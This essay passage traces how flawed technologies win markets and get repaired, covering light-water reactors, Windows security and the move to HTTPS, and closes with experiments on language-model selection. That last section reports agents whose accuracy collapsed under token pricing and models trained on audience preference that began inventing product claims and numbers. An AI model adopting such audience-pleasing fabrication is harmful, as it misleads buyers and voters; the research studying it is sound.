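Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, needed a reactor that would fit in a submarine. Gas-cooled graphite was a poor candidate. According to Atomic Insights' *Water vs. Gas Cooled Reactors*, Britain's first gas-cooled power reactors had to be several times larger than a water reactor of the same output. Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design* recounts that the Navy tried liquid sodium as a coolant in its second nuclear submarine, USS Seawolf, but replaced that reactor with a pressurised-water one after a few years. Cowan notes that Rickover had chosen light water before other studies were finished.

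The same people and companies brought the Navy's choice into civilian power. Rickover wanted to build a reactor for an aircraft carrier, and he proposed a civilian plant so that the work could continue if the government shelved the carrier. The proposal became the Shippingport plant in Pennsylvania, which started up in 1957. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the government agency in charge of nuclear technology, had wanted to do more research first but lost the argument. By the end of 1960, the Navy's programme had launched 13 nuclear ships and had 33 under construction. Its main reactor suppliers, Westinghouse and General Electric, had finished or begun eight power reactors in the United States and Europe.

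The government also supported the wider industry. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies, partly for fear that Britain or the Soviet Union would get ahead. According to Walker and Wellock's *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (2010), no reactor type had yet emerged as the most promising. The AEC therefore paid for research on several types and helped utilities build demonstration plants.

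In 1957 Congress capped the damages a nuclear plant's owner would have to pay after an accident, and the government agreed to pay damages above the cap. General Electric and Westinghouse had said they would not sell commercial reactors without such protection. Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues (2016), in *Innovation Pathway Study*, a history prepared for the US Department of Energy, put the lowest estimate of the protection's value at about $14 billion up to 2005. That is more than the $12.7 billion the Atomic Energy Commission spent on civilian power reactor research between 1954 and 1972 (both figures are in 2010 dollars). Because of the cap, the price of nuclear electricity did not reflect all the potential harm to bystanders. But the cap covered every type of reactor, so it did more to help nuclear power compete with coal than to help light-water reactors compete with graphite reactors.

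American export support favoured light water. Cowan reports that US subsidies in Europe applied only to reactor types already tested in the United States. France had hoped that Euratom, the European atomic energy community, would spread the French gas-cooled graphite design, but France sold its last one, to Spain, in 1967. Europe's willingness to abandon its own technology reassured American utilities about light water, and American orders reassured the Europeans. According to a 1978 history quoted in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*, light water completely dominated the world market by the end of 1975, and CANDU was the only potential competitor left.

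### Orders before experience

In 1963 General Electric offered to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed price of $66 million. The contract was called "turnkey" because the utility would only have to turn a key to start the plant. General Electric outbid Westinghouse and the makers of coal-fired plants, and it expected to lose money. The plant was expected to produce electricity at 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, which Cowan says was 60% below the cost the AEC had quoted a year earlier. Westinghouse soon made similar offers. The two companies sold 13 or 14 turnkey plants, depending on the definition, before they stopped in 1966, and they lost hundreds of millions of dollars on them.

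Utilities kept buying reactors even when they had to bear the risk of cost overruns themselves. Walker and Wellock, historians at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), give the figures for what one utility executive called the "great bandwagon market".

| Year | Reactors ordered in the United States | Share of all generating capacity ordered |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 4 | 17% |
| 1966 | 20 | 36% |
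| 1967 | 31 | 49% |
| 1968 | 17 | 47% |

Liebowitz and Margolis expect the owner of a better technology to sell at a loss to win a market. But here the discounts were a poor signal of quality. Gillespie and colleagues found that General Electric and Westinghouse could sustain losses that other interested companies could not, so how much they discounted depended partly on their size.

The buyers had little evidence of how the reactors they ordered would perform. In 1968 the largest light-water reactor with a full year of operation produced 200 megawatts, while the average reactor ordered that year was designed for 926. About 45 utilities had ordered or built nuclear plants before Oyster Creek began commercial operation in late 1969.

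Cowan cites an estimate that completing the first plant cut the cost of later ones by 12%, and completing the second cut it by another 4%. But other changes outweighed these savings. Gillespie and colleagues report that plants begun in 1966–67 cost about twice their owners' first estimates, and those begun in 1970–71 about three and a half times. They list larger and more complex designs, inexperienced utilities and new safety rules among the likely causes. Arthur's model assumes that adoption makes a technology more attractive, but here the expectation of falling costs was enough to bring in orders even though costs were rising.

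### Whether an inferior design won

Cowan calls a technology superior if it would have produced the greatest net benefit had it been the one to survive. This definition is hard to apply because nobody knows how gas-cooled or heavy-water reactors would have turned out if the Navy had funded them. Whether light water was a sensible choice in 1963 is a separate question.

Light water looked competitive on the cost estimates of the time. A 1954 summary put electricity from a boiling-water reactor at 6.4 mills (tenths of a cent) per kilowatt-hour and from a pressurised-water reactor at 6.8. The estimate was 6.5 for a fast breeder, which makes new fuel as it runs, and 10.3 for a sodium-cooled graphite reactor. The summary's author warned that even the gap between 6.4 and 10.3 might be within the margin of error. The figures Cowan quotes from it omit heavy-water and gas-cooled graphite reactors,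 which became light water's main rivals abroad.

The demonstration plants provided better evidence. Gillespie and colleagues found that light water was the most economical and reliable type in the AEC's programme. The sodium-cooled graphite plant at Hallam, Nebraska, suffered equipment failures, and the AEC dropped the design in 1964. Heavy-water projects ran late and had operating problems. The AEC signed a contract for the Fermi fast breeder near Detroit even though its own safety advisers had called for more research, and the reactor had a core meltdown in 1966. Utilities therefore had good reasons to prefer light water to the alternatives available in the United States.

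These results are weaker evidence about what light water's rivals could have become. The Navy had been running a pressurised-water prototype since 1953, so light water entered the comparison with years of extra development. The programme's only gas-cooled graphite plant, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, was not finished until 1967, after the turnkey offers had ended. The AEC also narrowed its support to light water before most utilities had bought a reactor, so government selection preceded the market's increasing returns.

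Later performance gives Cowan some support. In international operating data up to 1987, heavy-water reactors did better than light-water ones. Light water looked much better when he compared national averages, largely because of Belgium and Sweden, but it still came second to heavy water. The data did not account for differences in regulation.

Britain's experience is harder to interpret. It chose its own new gas-cooled design in 1965, and by 1972 the head of its state electricity company was calling the choice an economic catastrophe, according to *Why British nuclear flopped*. Yet Cowan notes that from the mid-1980s these reactors looked more reliable than any other type. A reactor can be expensive to build and still run well, and Britain built too few of this design to learn how large-scale production would have affected the price.

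None of these figures measures the risk of a serious accident. The accident history of graphite reactors counts against the simple story that the safer design lost. The Windscale fire of 1957 broke out in a British graphite reactor, and the reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 also used graphite as its moderator. Chernobyl's coolant was ordinary water. As the water boiled away, it absorbed fewer neutrons while the graphite kept slowing them, so the reaction sped up. In a light-water reactor, the water is the moderator, so losing it stops the chain reaction. Chernobyl also lacked the strong containment building that surrounds most Western light-water reactors.

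But Windscale's reactor was an air-cooled one that made plutonium for weapons, and Chernobyl's was a Soviet design, so neither accident involved the gas-cooled power reactors that competed with light-water reactors. Light-water reactors have melted down too, at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011. Severe accidents have been too few, and the plants and regulators too different, for anyone to rank the main designs by safety from the accident record.

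*The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* argues instead that the industry's commitment to light-water reactors kept engineers from developing a new, safer reactor. This is plausible, but it compares a working technology with one that nobody had finished, so it falls well short of establishing third-degree path dependence.

### Size and safety

Light-water reactors spread first because they were compact, which suited submarines, and later because they had fixed prices and government backing. Safety also helped to sell them, but mostly as reassurance. General Electric wanted utilities to see nuclear power as a safe alternative to fossil fuels. According to Physics Today, the naval reactors and Shippingport had run for a decade without serious problems, which people could take as proof that engineers had mastered safety. But those reactors were much smaller than the ones utilities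 were ordering.

After any reactor shuts down, radioactive decay in the fuel keeps producing heat. If the cooling water escapes and the emergency supply fails, this heat can melt the core. Walker and Wellock write that experts were confident the containment building of a small reactor would hold even then. But larger cores produce more decay heat, and manufacturers did not enlarge their containment buildings in proportion. In October 1967 an AEC task force concluded that a meltdown could breach the containment if emergency cooling failed. Utilities ordered 31 reactors that year and 17 the next.

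The move to larger reactors looks more like an avoidable mistake than the choice of light water over graphite, because smaller light-water reactors already existed. The smaller reactors might not have cost more. Vendors promised that bigger plants would be cheaper per unit of capacity, but a later US government analysis, which Gillespie and colleagues summarise, found that bigger plants were more expensive because they took so much longer to build. However, producing the same amount of electricity would have required more small reactors, each with its own chance of an accident, and utilities in 1967 didn't yet know how costs would turn out.

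### What regulation added

With dozens of large reactors on order, the AEC could no longer rely on containment alone, so it turned to emergency cooling systems that would flood the core if a pipe broke. In late 1970 and early 1971, its researchers tested the idea on an electrically heated model core nine inches long. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90% flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, but the result cast doubt on the methods engineers used to predict such accidents.

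The AEC tried to keep the tests quiet. It was under pressure to license plants faster, and a safety controversy could have slowed orders. In June 1971 it issued interim rules that limited how much heat a reactor could generate, so some plants would have to run at lower power. Critics forced public hearings, and a stricter rule followed in 1973. According to the NRC's *No Undue Risk*, some manufacturers then made significant changes to their fuel assemblies, and one utility closed an older plant rather than pay for the upgrades. The dispute also helped persuade Congress to break up the AEC, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The NRC took over regulation in 1975.

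Regulators could also order changes to operating reactors, a practice known as backfitting. Humboldt Bay Unit 3, a Californian reactor that opened in 1962, had to address 64 safety issues by 1976. The NRC tightened fire protection after a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant and stationed permanent inspectors at every site after Three Mile Island. In 1988 it issued a rule on coping with a complete loss of electrical power.

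The NRC says these measures have made today's plants safer than when they were built. The agency is judging its own work, but the changes were substantial. In terms of the Price equation, the changes improved safety by modifying reactors already in use, without affecting which design buyers chose. The basic design stayed the same. It uses ordinary water as both moderator and coolant, and its core still needs cooling after shutdown. At Fukushima, a tsunami knocked out the power for cooling, and three reactors melted down.

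Regulation may have strengthened the light-water reactor's position. Licensing rules developed alongside light-water reactors, so a company with a different design has to meet requirements written for them. Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* found that neither governments nor utilities pushed for other designs after the accidents. It suggested that a crisis of confidence in light water would be more likely to end nuclear construction altogether than to help a rival design.

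American utility executives took a similar view when they considered what to build next. According to the *Abridged History of Reactor and Fuel Cycle Technologies Development*, they demanded safer and simpler reactors and accepted that wider safety margins would raise construction costs. But they rejected any radical departure from proven technology and strongly favoured staying with light water.

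## Windows and the unencrypted web

Regulators made light-water reactors safer without changing which design utilities bought. Microsoft's Windows operating system and HTTP, the protocol that delivers web pages, both became dominant while they were easy to attack. Both were later repaired more thoroughly than the reactors, mostly without regulators. Microsoft fixed Windows, and browser makers and a nonprofit moved nearly all web traffic to HTTPS, an encrypted form of HTTP.

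### Courting developers

The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that the weak security of Windows was a rational choice for a company trying to win a market with strong network effects, not the result of careless engineering, as critics often claimed. Such a market tends to have one winner, so a vendor has to release its product early. It also has to appeal to developers even more than to users, because a wide choice of programs attracts buyers.

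Security delays a release and makes programs harder to write, because it restricts what they may do. Windows 95 and 98 had almost no security. Windows NT could limit what each program could access, but most programs ran with an administrator's full powers, so the limits rarely mattered. Anderson thought the incentives to release early and make programs easy to write explained the industry's habit of promising to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". The market rewarded systems that were easy to write programs for, and weak security spread along with them.

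Buyers did little to correct this because they could not tell secure software from insecure software. Anderson compared them to buyers of used cars in a town with 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. A buyer who can't tell them apart will offer $2,000, the average. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars are left and the price falls to $1,000. Official certificates were supposed to show buyers which software was secure, but the vendor paid the laboratory that tested its product and could shop around for the most lenient one.

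Much of the harm from poorly protected computers also fell on people other than their owners. In early 2000, attackers took over thousands of these computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. The economist Hal Varian pointed out that someone might pay $100 to protect their own computer but would hardly pay $1 to stop it from being used against Amazon.

Anderson's paper explains why security starts out low. *Information Security Economics*, by Anderson and Moore, describes what happens later. Once a vendor is dominant, it has less need to court developers, and it may add more security than users need, designed to make it harder for them to leave. Makers of AI agent software have since added security late in much the same way.

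The theory fits Windows NT better than Windows 95. Microsoft built Windows 95 for home computers with little memory and usually no permanent network connection, so its security might have been weak even without a race. Windows NT already had the protection, but it went largely unused because using it would have meant more work for developers.

### Worse is better

Richard Gabriel, who worked on the programming language Lisp, wrote the essay *The Rise of Worse is Better* around 1990 to explain why the Unix operating system and the C programming language had spread so much further than Lisp. His explanation of how flawed software spreads did not depend on a race between vendors.

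He contrasted two schools of design that both value simplicity, correctness, consistency and completeness. The one he called the MIT approach allows no incorrect behaviour and accepts complicated internals if they make the system simple to use. The New Jersey approach, named after the home of Unix, puts simple internals first and will sacrifice some of the other qualities to keep them simple.

In his example, an interruption cuts short a long job that the operating system is doing for a program. An MIT designer would have the system back out and restart the job, so the program wouldn't have to handle the interruption. The Unix designers let the job fail and return an error code. This made Unix easier to write, but every programmer had to remember to check for the error and retry the job.

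Gabriel argued that software with simple internals spreads more easily because it is easy to adapt to new machines, including small and slow ones. He estimated that Unix and C provided 50–80% of what people wanted. Once they were everywhere, users came to expect less, and many experts had a reason to improve them. He predicted that by 1995 the world would have a good operating system, Unix, and a good programming language, C++.

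Microsoft wrote Windows largely in C and C++. As one of its simplifications, C does not check whether data fits into the space a program has set aside for it. An attacker can send too much data, overwrite neighbouring memory and take control of the machine. Three of the worst worms of 2001 to 2003 used this kind of flaw, known as a buffer overflow, to attack Windows machines.

Gabriel admitted that he was caricaturing the New Jersey approach, and he discussed only simple systems that succeeded. Many others must have failed, so the essay can't establish how much simplicity helps. It does describe how a flawed product can improve because it has spread. But Gabriel also said the first version has to be basically good, a condition that people who quote the slogan tend to forget.

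### Worms and the Gates memo

A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from one computer to another. In July 2001 the Code Red worm infected more than 300,000 computers through Microsoft's web server, according to Rashid's *Microsoft’s Trustworthy Computing, Security Still Priority 10 Years Later* (2012). Another worm, Nimda, followed in September. Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* (2012) says that these two worms and the "I Love You" email worm of 2000 led Bill Gates to act.

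On 15 January 2002 Gates sent all Microsoft employees a memo that made security the company's highest priority. When the choice was between adding features and fixing security problems, he wrote, "we need to choose security". His reasons were commercial, since Microsoft was moving into online services and he expected customers to refuse those services if they did not trust the company's software.

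Reactions to the memo were mixed. The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed it in full and pointed out that Microsoft had made the change to its Outlook email program, Gates's example of good practice, only after years of public humiliation. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Microsoft and "Trustworthy Computing"* (2002) that he could not tell whether the memo was a real change or marketing.

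Microsoft planned for about 7,000 programmers to stop development for February 2002 and take security training, according to USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*. It then created the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of checks throughout a product's development. Microsoft's *Trustworthy Computing at 10* says the aim was to catch problems early instead of adding security at the end.

Better methods for writing new software did not fix the copies of Windows that people already had. In January 2003, a year after the memo, the Slammer worm infected about 75,000 machines running Microsoft's database software, most of them within ten minutes. The Blaster worm infected millions of Windows computers that August. Microsoft had released fixes for the flaws these worms exploited six months before Slammer and almost four weeks before Blaster, but many owners had not installed them.

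Fixing bugs one at a time has the deeper weakness of favouring the attacker, as Anderson illustrated with a hypothetical version of Windows. It has a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug a year. A defender who tests for 10 million hours finds about 10,000, or 1% of the total, so the attacker's bug is probably not among them. (Anderson gave the defender's figures as 100,000 and 10%, which would take 100 million hours, but the attacker has the advantage either way.) One solution he suggested was to remove a whole class of bugs at once, for example with a better compiler, the tool that turns code into something a machine can run.

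Patching still has some value, though. In *Security Economics*, Anderson (2012) recalled that his student Andy Ozment had analysed bug reports and concluded that software does improve with age.

### The 2004 service pack

In August 2004 Microsoft released Service Pack 2, a free update to Windows XP. It switched on a firewall, which blocks unexpected connections from other computers, and Microsoft used it to press users to accept automatic updates. Microsoft also recompiled much of the system to catch many buffer overflows.

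Windows XP had included a firewall since its release in 2001, but it was off by default until Microsoft changed the setting in 2004. Most people never touched the setting, so the change protected them even if they knew nothing about worms. The firewall interfered with some existing programs until users allowed them through. In the mid-1990s, developers might have responded by favouring another system, but by 2004 Windows ran on more than nine in ten personal computers, so they adapted their programs.

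This fits Anderson and Moore's account of when vendors add security, but only partly supports their account of why. Microsoft did pursue one project that looked like an attempt at lock-in. *Gates Memo* promoted Palladium, a plan to build security into both PC hardware and Windows, to customers in 2003. Anderson thought this kind of "trusted computing" was better suited to tying people to Windows and Office than to keeping their computers free of infection. According to his 2012 paper, Microsoft couldn't make Palladium work and left it out of Windows Vista, the next version. But the firewall and automatic updates protected users without making it much harder to leave Windows.

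Most measurements of the new development process's effect come from Microsoft. The company counted 119 vulnerabilities disclosed in Windows XP within a year of its release, and 66 in Vista, the first desktop version to go through the whole process, within a year of its own. Many more people were looking for vulnerabilities by 2007, so the real improvement may have been larger than the 45% fall suggests.

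Microsoft's malware-removal tool also found fewer infections on computers running XP with Service Pack 2 than on those running older versions of XP. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because people who install updates promptly tend to be careful in other ways too. Silicon UK's *Microsoft’s Trustworthy Computing* reported that experts inside and outside the company thought Windows had become harder to compromise in the ten years after the memo.

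### Whether Windows was only a bigger target

Part of Windows' reputation for poor security came from its popularity. An attacker who writes a worm for the most common system reaches the most machines, so an unpopular system can look secure because few people attack it.

Code Red attacked Microsoft's web server at a time when its rival Apache ran more than half of all websites. This is a common reply, but the evidence is weaker than it seems because Microsoft's share of machines was higher than its share of websites, since one machine can host thousands of sites.

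A better test is to compare Windows with itself over time. It remained by far the most popular desktop system throughout the 2000s, and criminals had more to gain from attacking it as people started to bank and shop online. Yet fast worms like Blaster became rare after 2004, although Conficker infected millions of computers from late 2008. If popularity alone had explained the worms, they should have become more common, so the design of the software made a real difference.

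A flaw can do more harm in a popular product. A vendor that postpones security until it has won the market will have the most users to protect when its product is most attractive to attackers.

### Why the web stayed unencrypted

HTTP sends web pages as readable text. Anyone who controls part of the route, such as an internet provider, a government or someone on the same Wi-Fi network, can read a page or change it on the way. HTTPS encrypts the connection and checks that the site is the one it appears to be. The browser company Netscape introduced it in the mid-1990s, but 55–70% of page loads still used plain HTTP in 2015, according to *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019).

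To offer HTTPS, a website needs a certificate from a certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust to confirm who controls a web address. In 2015 the five largest authorities that sold certificates charged an average of $178 a year for a basic one. Symantec charged $597 more for a more modern type of key. Administrators often needed over an hour to install a certificate and had to repeat the work every year or so. A 2013 study found that only 45% of certificates were correctly configured. About a fifth lapsed before their owners renewed them, and visitors could then see an alarming warning that made the site look worse than one without HTTPS.

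The site's owner bore all of these costs, while most of the benefit went to visitors, who rarely noticed the difference. Aertsen (2016), in *How to bring HTTPS to the masses*, likewise blamed the delay on technical complexity and adverse economic incentives. According to Helme, in *The encrypted web is coming*, hosting companies, which run websites for people without their own servers, often sold HTTPS as a premium extra.

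The installed base played a smaller part. Every major browser could load both kinds of page, so a new website gained nothing from other sites using HTTP. New sites chose HTTP because it was free and worked immediately. Sites that depended on advertising were an exception. Browsers warn about or block insecure material on an HTTPS page, so these sites had to wait until their advertisers also supported HTTPS.

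### Free certificates, warnings and search ranking

In December 2015 a nonprofit group opened Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority that issues free certificates automatically. Engineers from Mozilla, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the University of Michigan had designed it. A program on the website's server requests the certificate, proves that it controls the address, installs the certificate and renews it. Certificates last only 90 days, partly to push administrators to automate. Browsers accepted the certificates from the start because IdenTrust, an established authority, had vouched for Let's Encrypt.

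By January 2019 Let's Encrypt had issued 538 million certificates, and it spent about $3 million in 2018, not counting donated services. By Liebowitz and Margolis's standard, the unencrypted web of the early 2010s is a stronger candidate for an avoidable error than QWERTY or the light-water reactor. Engineers knew of the danger, a safer alternative worked, and the main obstacle was cheap to remove. But the error came more from price and indifference than from lock-in.

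Many website owners got HTTPS without having to choose it, because about 200 hosting providers built Let's Encrypt into their services and some switched on HTTPS for every customer. One company, Unified Layer, hosted 27% of the publicly accessible addresses with a Let's Encrypt certificate.

Google and the other browser makers, meanwhile, made HTTP less attractive to site owners. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) lists several of these measures. Google's search engine gave secure sites a slight advantage in its rankings. Browsers reserved some new features for HTTPS pages. In early 2017 Chrome and Firefox began warning people who were about to type a password or card number into an HTTP page, and in 2018 Chrome began labelling all HTTP pages "Not secure".

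| Year | Chrome page loads over HTTPS | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 30–45% | Range across operating systems |
| Early 2017 | 63% on Android, 77% on Windows | United States only |
| 2019 | 72–95% | Range across operating systems |
| About 2020 | 95–99% | Approximate level at which growth slowed |
| 2025 | 84% on Linux, 95% on Windows | All sites, including devices on local networks |
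| 2025 | 97% on Linux, 98% on Windows, over 99% on Android and Mac | Public sites only |

The 2017 figures come from Felt and colleagues, the 2019 range from Aas and colleagues, and the rest from *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025).

The measures overlapped, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Let's Encrypt helped small sites most. Its certificates covered only 3.7% of new secure connections in a test version of Firefox in September 2019, because the busiest sites used other authorities. Thompson, Savage and colleagues (2018) found that a minority of popular sites accounted for most encrypted page views. Among 100 leading sites that Google did not own, the share that sent visitors to HTTPS by default rose from 24% to 44% in the year to February 2017. Felt and colleagues attribute this to public demand and to the features that browsers had reserved for HTTPS.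 Among a million sites, most of them much smaller, the share rose from 5% to 10% in about ten months, a rise they credit to Let's Encrypt and the hosting platforms.

Nobody seems to have isolated the effect of the search ranking. Google called it a very lightweight signal, so its influence was probably minor. HTTPS use was far lower in Japan and South Korea in 2017, even though the same browsers and free certificates were available there. Felt and colleagues could not explain why.

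Ordering sites to adopt HTTPS also worked. The White House required federal agencies to use it, and 18F's *Tracking the US government's progress on moving to HTTPS* (2017) found that the share of federal sites using HTTPS rose from a clear minority to a clear majority, overtaking the private sector. 18F was itself a government technology team, but it published the data behind this finding.

### From labels to locked doors

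Browser makers strengthened their warnings about HTTP as it became rarer. In 2015 a browser that interrupted every insecure page load would have interrupted most browsing, and its users could have switched to a rival. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) write in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that the "Not secure" label was the strongest warning possible at that time without spoiling the experience. But people overlook labels, and this one appeared only after the connection had exposed their data.

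Since October 2026, Chrome has asked all users by default for permission before opening a public site without HTTPS. The setting had been optional since 2022. *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that almost 95% of desktop users see no such warning in a given week.

Google can now set deadlines for the whole web. In December 2026, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities that use a common type of key called ECDSA P-256. The change is part of a move to encryption that quantum computers could not break. Sites that rely on these authorities have less than four months to get a new certificate before Chrome starts showing their visitors a full-page warning.

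### Repair by the incumbent and repair by gatekeepers

Microsoft repaired its own product by making each version of Windows safer than the last. In the Price equation, this falls under the mutation term. The web had no owner who could do the same, but a few gatekeepers between websites and their visitors made switching to encryption cheap and then penalised sites that didn't switch. The web therefore improved mainly through selection, as sites left one protocol for another.

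Both repairs had three things in common.

| Condition | Windows | The web |
|---|---|---|
| Backward compatibility | Most existing programs kept working | Browsers accepted both protocols, and old links could redirect to secure pages |
| Visible harm | Worms disrupted customers' own computers and made headlines | Reports of surveillance and tampering alarmed engineers, and browsers then warned users |
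| An actor able to change defaults | Microsoft, through updates | Browser makers and hosting companies |

Compatibility made it inexpensive to move the web from HTTP to HTTPS. In Arthur's model, the cost of reversing a lead grows roughly with the square of its length, and HTTP had led for two decades. But that lead did very little to stop individual sites from switching, because a site that switched kept its visitors. Microsoft had less freedom to change Windows, because removing old features would have broken the many programs that depended on them, and those programs were the main reason people bought Windows.

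A computer infected with Blaster kept restarting, so its owner knew that something was wrong and that Windows was involved. People whose web traffic was being read noticed nothing, so engineers who understood the risk had to put a warning where users would see it. Bad advice from a chatbot is closer to intercepted web traffic, but a warning would be harder to design because a browser can detect a missing certificate automatically, and there is no comparable test for flattery.

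In both cases, market dominance gave companies the power to change defaults. Microsoft could protect hundreds of millions of people with one update because they all used Windows, and website owners meet Chrome's deadlines because so many of their visitors use Chrome. The same power would let a dominant company impose a harmful default just as quickly. Microsoft began using its power to improve security when worms threatened its sales, several years after it had won the desktop market. The browser makers acted after public alarm about surveillance, and they did not have to redesign a product of their own that made money from being insecure.

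Two successes can't prove that all three conditions are necessary, but home routers and office intranets provide a partial test. They often use addresses that millions of separate networks share. No certificate authority can verify who owns such an address, so these devices cannot easily get a certificate that browsers trust. Thompson and colleagues found that these addresses account for the largest part of the remaining HTTP traffic. Chrome has the same control over defaults here as on the rest of the web, but its new warning exempts these addresses because their owners have no easy way to switch to HTTPS.

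## Experiments on what markets and audiences reward

The contests over keyboards, reactors and operating systems each happened once, while prices, rivals and rules were all changing, and nobody can rerun them with only one condition changed. Language models are easy to copy, so researchers can run the same small market many times and change only what it rewards. They can also ask people to choose between two answers. Both kinds of experiment estimate whether better-aligned systems tend to be adopted more or less, at least under the conditions the researchers set.

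### A market for arithmetic

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) simulated a market of twenty AI agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, all the agents answered the same problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936).

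Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 units per answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 units for every wrong answer. In the other, mistakes cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit for each token they wrote. (A token is a word or part of a word, and AI companies usually charge by the token.) An agent went bankrupt and was replaced when its balance fell below zero. To create the replacement, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable agents at random and had Claude rewrite its prompt "with variation", so the setup met Lewontin's conditions by design.

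They also ran a neutral version with no payments, in which they removed two agents at random each round and copied randomly chosen survivors. The table gives averages over ten runs of each version.

| Version | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens per answer, round 1 | Tokens per answer, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
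| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The neutral version controls for the possibility that Claude might improve prompts simply by rewriting them. Accuracy in that version rose from 38% to 67%, which was not statistically significant with only ten runs. Final accuracy was still significantly higher in the market with fines, but up to half of that market's improvement may have come from rewriting alone. The fall in accuracy in the token market is more convincing, because any drift from rewriting seems to have been upward.

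The agents could not have planned this, because they had no memory and nobody told them the payment rule or how they were doing. The surviving prompts in the token market contained phrases like "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", while those in the market with fines included "Double-check your calculations".

In 8 of the 10 token-market runs, all twenty final agents descended from a single founder. That never happened in the neutral runs, where an average of 6.7 founders still had descendants at the end. Terse agents took over because they lost money more slowly. This was not the kind of lock-in Arthur described, because a prompt gained nothing from being common. The average agent in the final round earned 100 units and wrote 160 tokens, so it was still losing about 60 units and there was still pressure to write less.

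The experiment gives some support to both sides of the domestication dispute. In both markets, the researchers controlled all reproduction, as Boudry and Friederich say AI developers do. The market with fines produced accurate agents, while the token market produced agents that were nearly always wrong.

### Correlated traits

Accuracy fell in the token market because it was a correlated trait, tied to the number of tokens an agent wrote, and not because anyone paid for wrong answers or objected to right ones. Claude does long multiplication more reliably when it writes out the steps. The researchers had switched off its extended thinking, a mode in which it reasons at length before answering, so agents that wrote less also did less working.

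Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. It was almost as strong in the neutral runs, at 0.78, so the link was already in the model and was not created by selection. Charging for tokens therefore reduced accuracy along with token use.

In Price equation terms, an agent's growth factor depended only on its costs. Agents with higher costs were also more accurate, so the covariance between growth and accuracy was negative.

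Correlations like the one between written reasoning and accuracy in arithmetic depend on the technology. An agent with a calculator could answer both briefly and correctly, so charging per token would do little harm to its accuracy. Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because its link with written reasoning was already well known. They warn that other links are harder to anticipate, and cite the finding that models trained to write insecure code became misaligned in unrelated ways.

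The result comes from one model doing one kind of task, with settings the researchers had adjusted in a pilot. It shows that selection can ruin a trait that isn't rewarded, but not how often this happens in real markets.

### Simulated customers, voters and readers

Pilgrim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Batu El and James Zou, who in October 2025 trained models on an audience's choices. El and Zou retrained existing models instead of replacing bankrupt ones, so the change they studied falls mostly under the mutation term of the Price equation. They named the result "Moloch's bargain", meaning that models gain competitive success but become less aligned.

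Two small models with about 8 billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3.1, wrote sales pitches for products, campaign speeches for politicians and social media posts about news articles. Their instructions were to stay faithful to the source. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini acted as the audience. It received a short biography, sometimes of a film character such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, and chose between two texts as that person would.

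El and Zou compared two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trains a model on the texts its audience preferred. Text feedback also trains the model to predict what audience members thought of each text, which gives it some information about the reasons for their choices.

Each trained model then competed against its untrained version. The excess win rate is the percentage of contests the trained model won, minus the 50% expected if training had made no difference. A separate model, GPT-4o, checked the texts for several kinds of harm. The table gives the results for text feedback with the biographical audience.

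| Task and model | Excess win rate (points) | Harm checked | Rate before training | Rate after training | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% | +40% |
| Sales, Llama | +5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14% |
| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.22% | +27% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.9 | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26% |
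| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | +189% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.4 | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% | −29% |

"Disinformation" here means only numbers or quantitative claims that were missing from the source, as identified by GPT-4o. A post that raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80 counted, but a false accusation with no number in it did not. The misrepresentation check was broader and drew on the US law against deceptive trade practices. In one example, the untrained model did not mention the material in its pitch for a watch case. After rejection fine-tuning, the model claimed "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it claimed the case was silicone, which the product description never mentioned.

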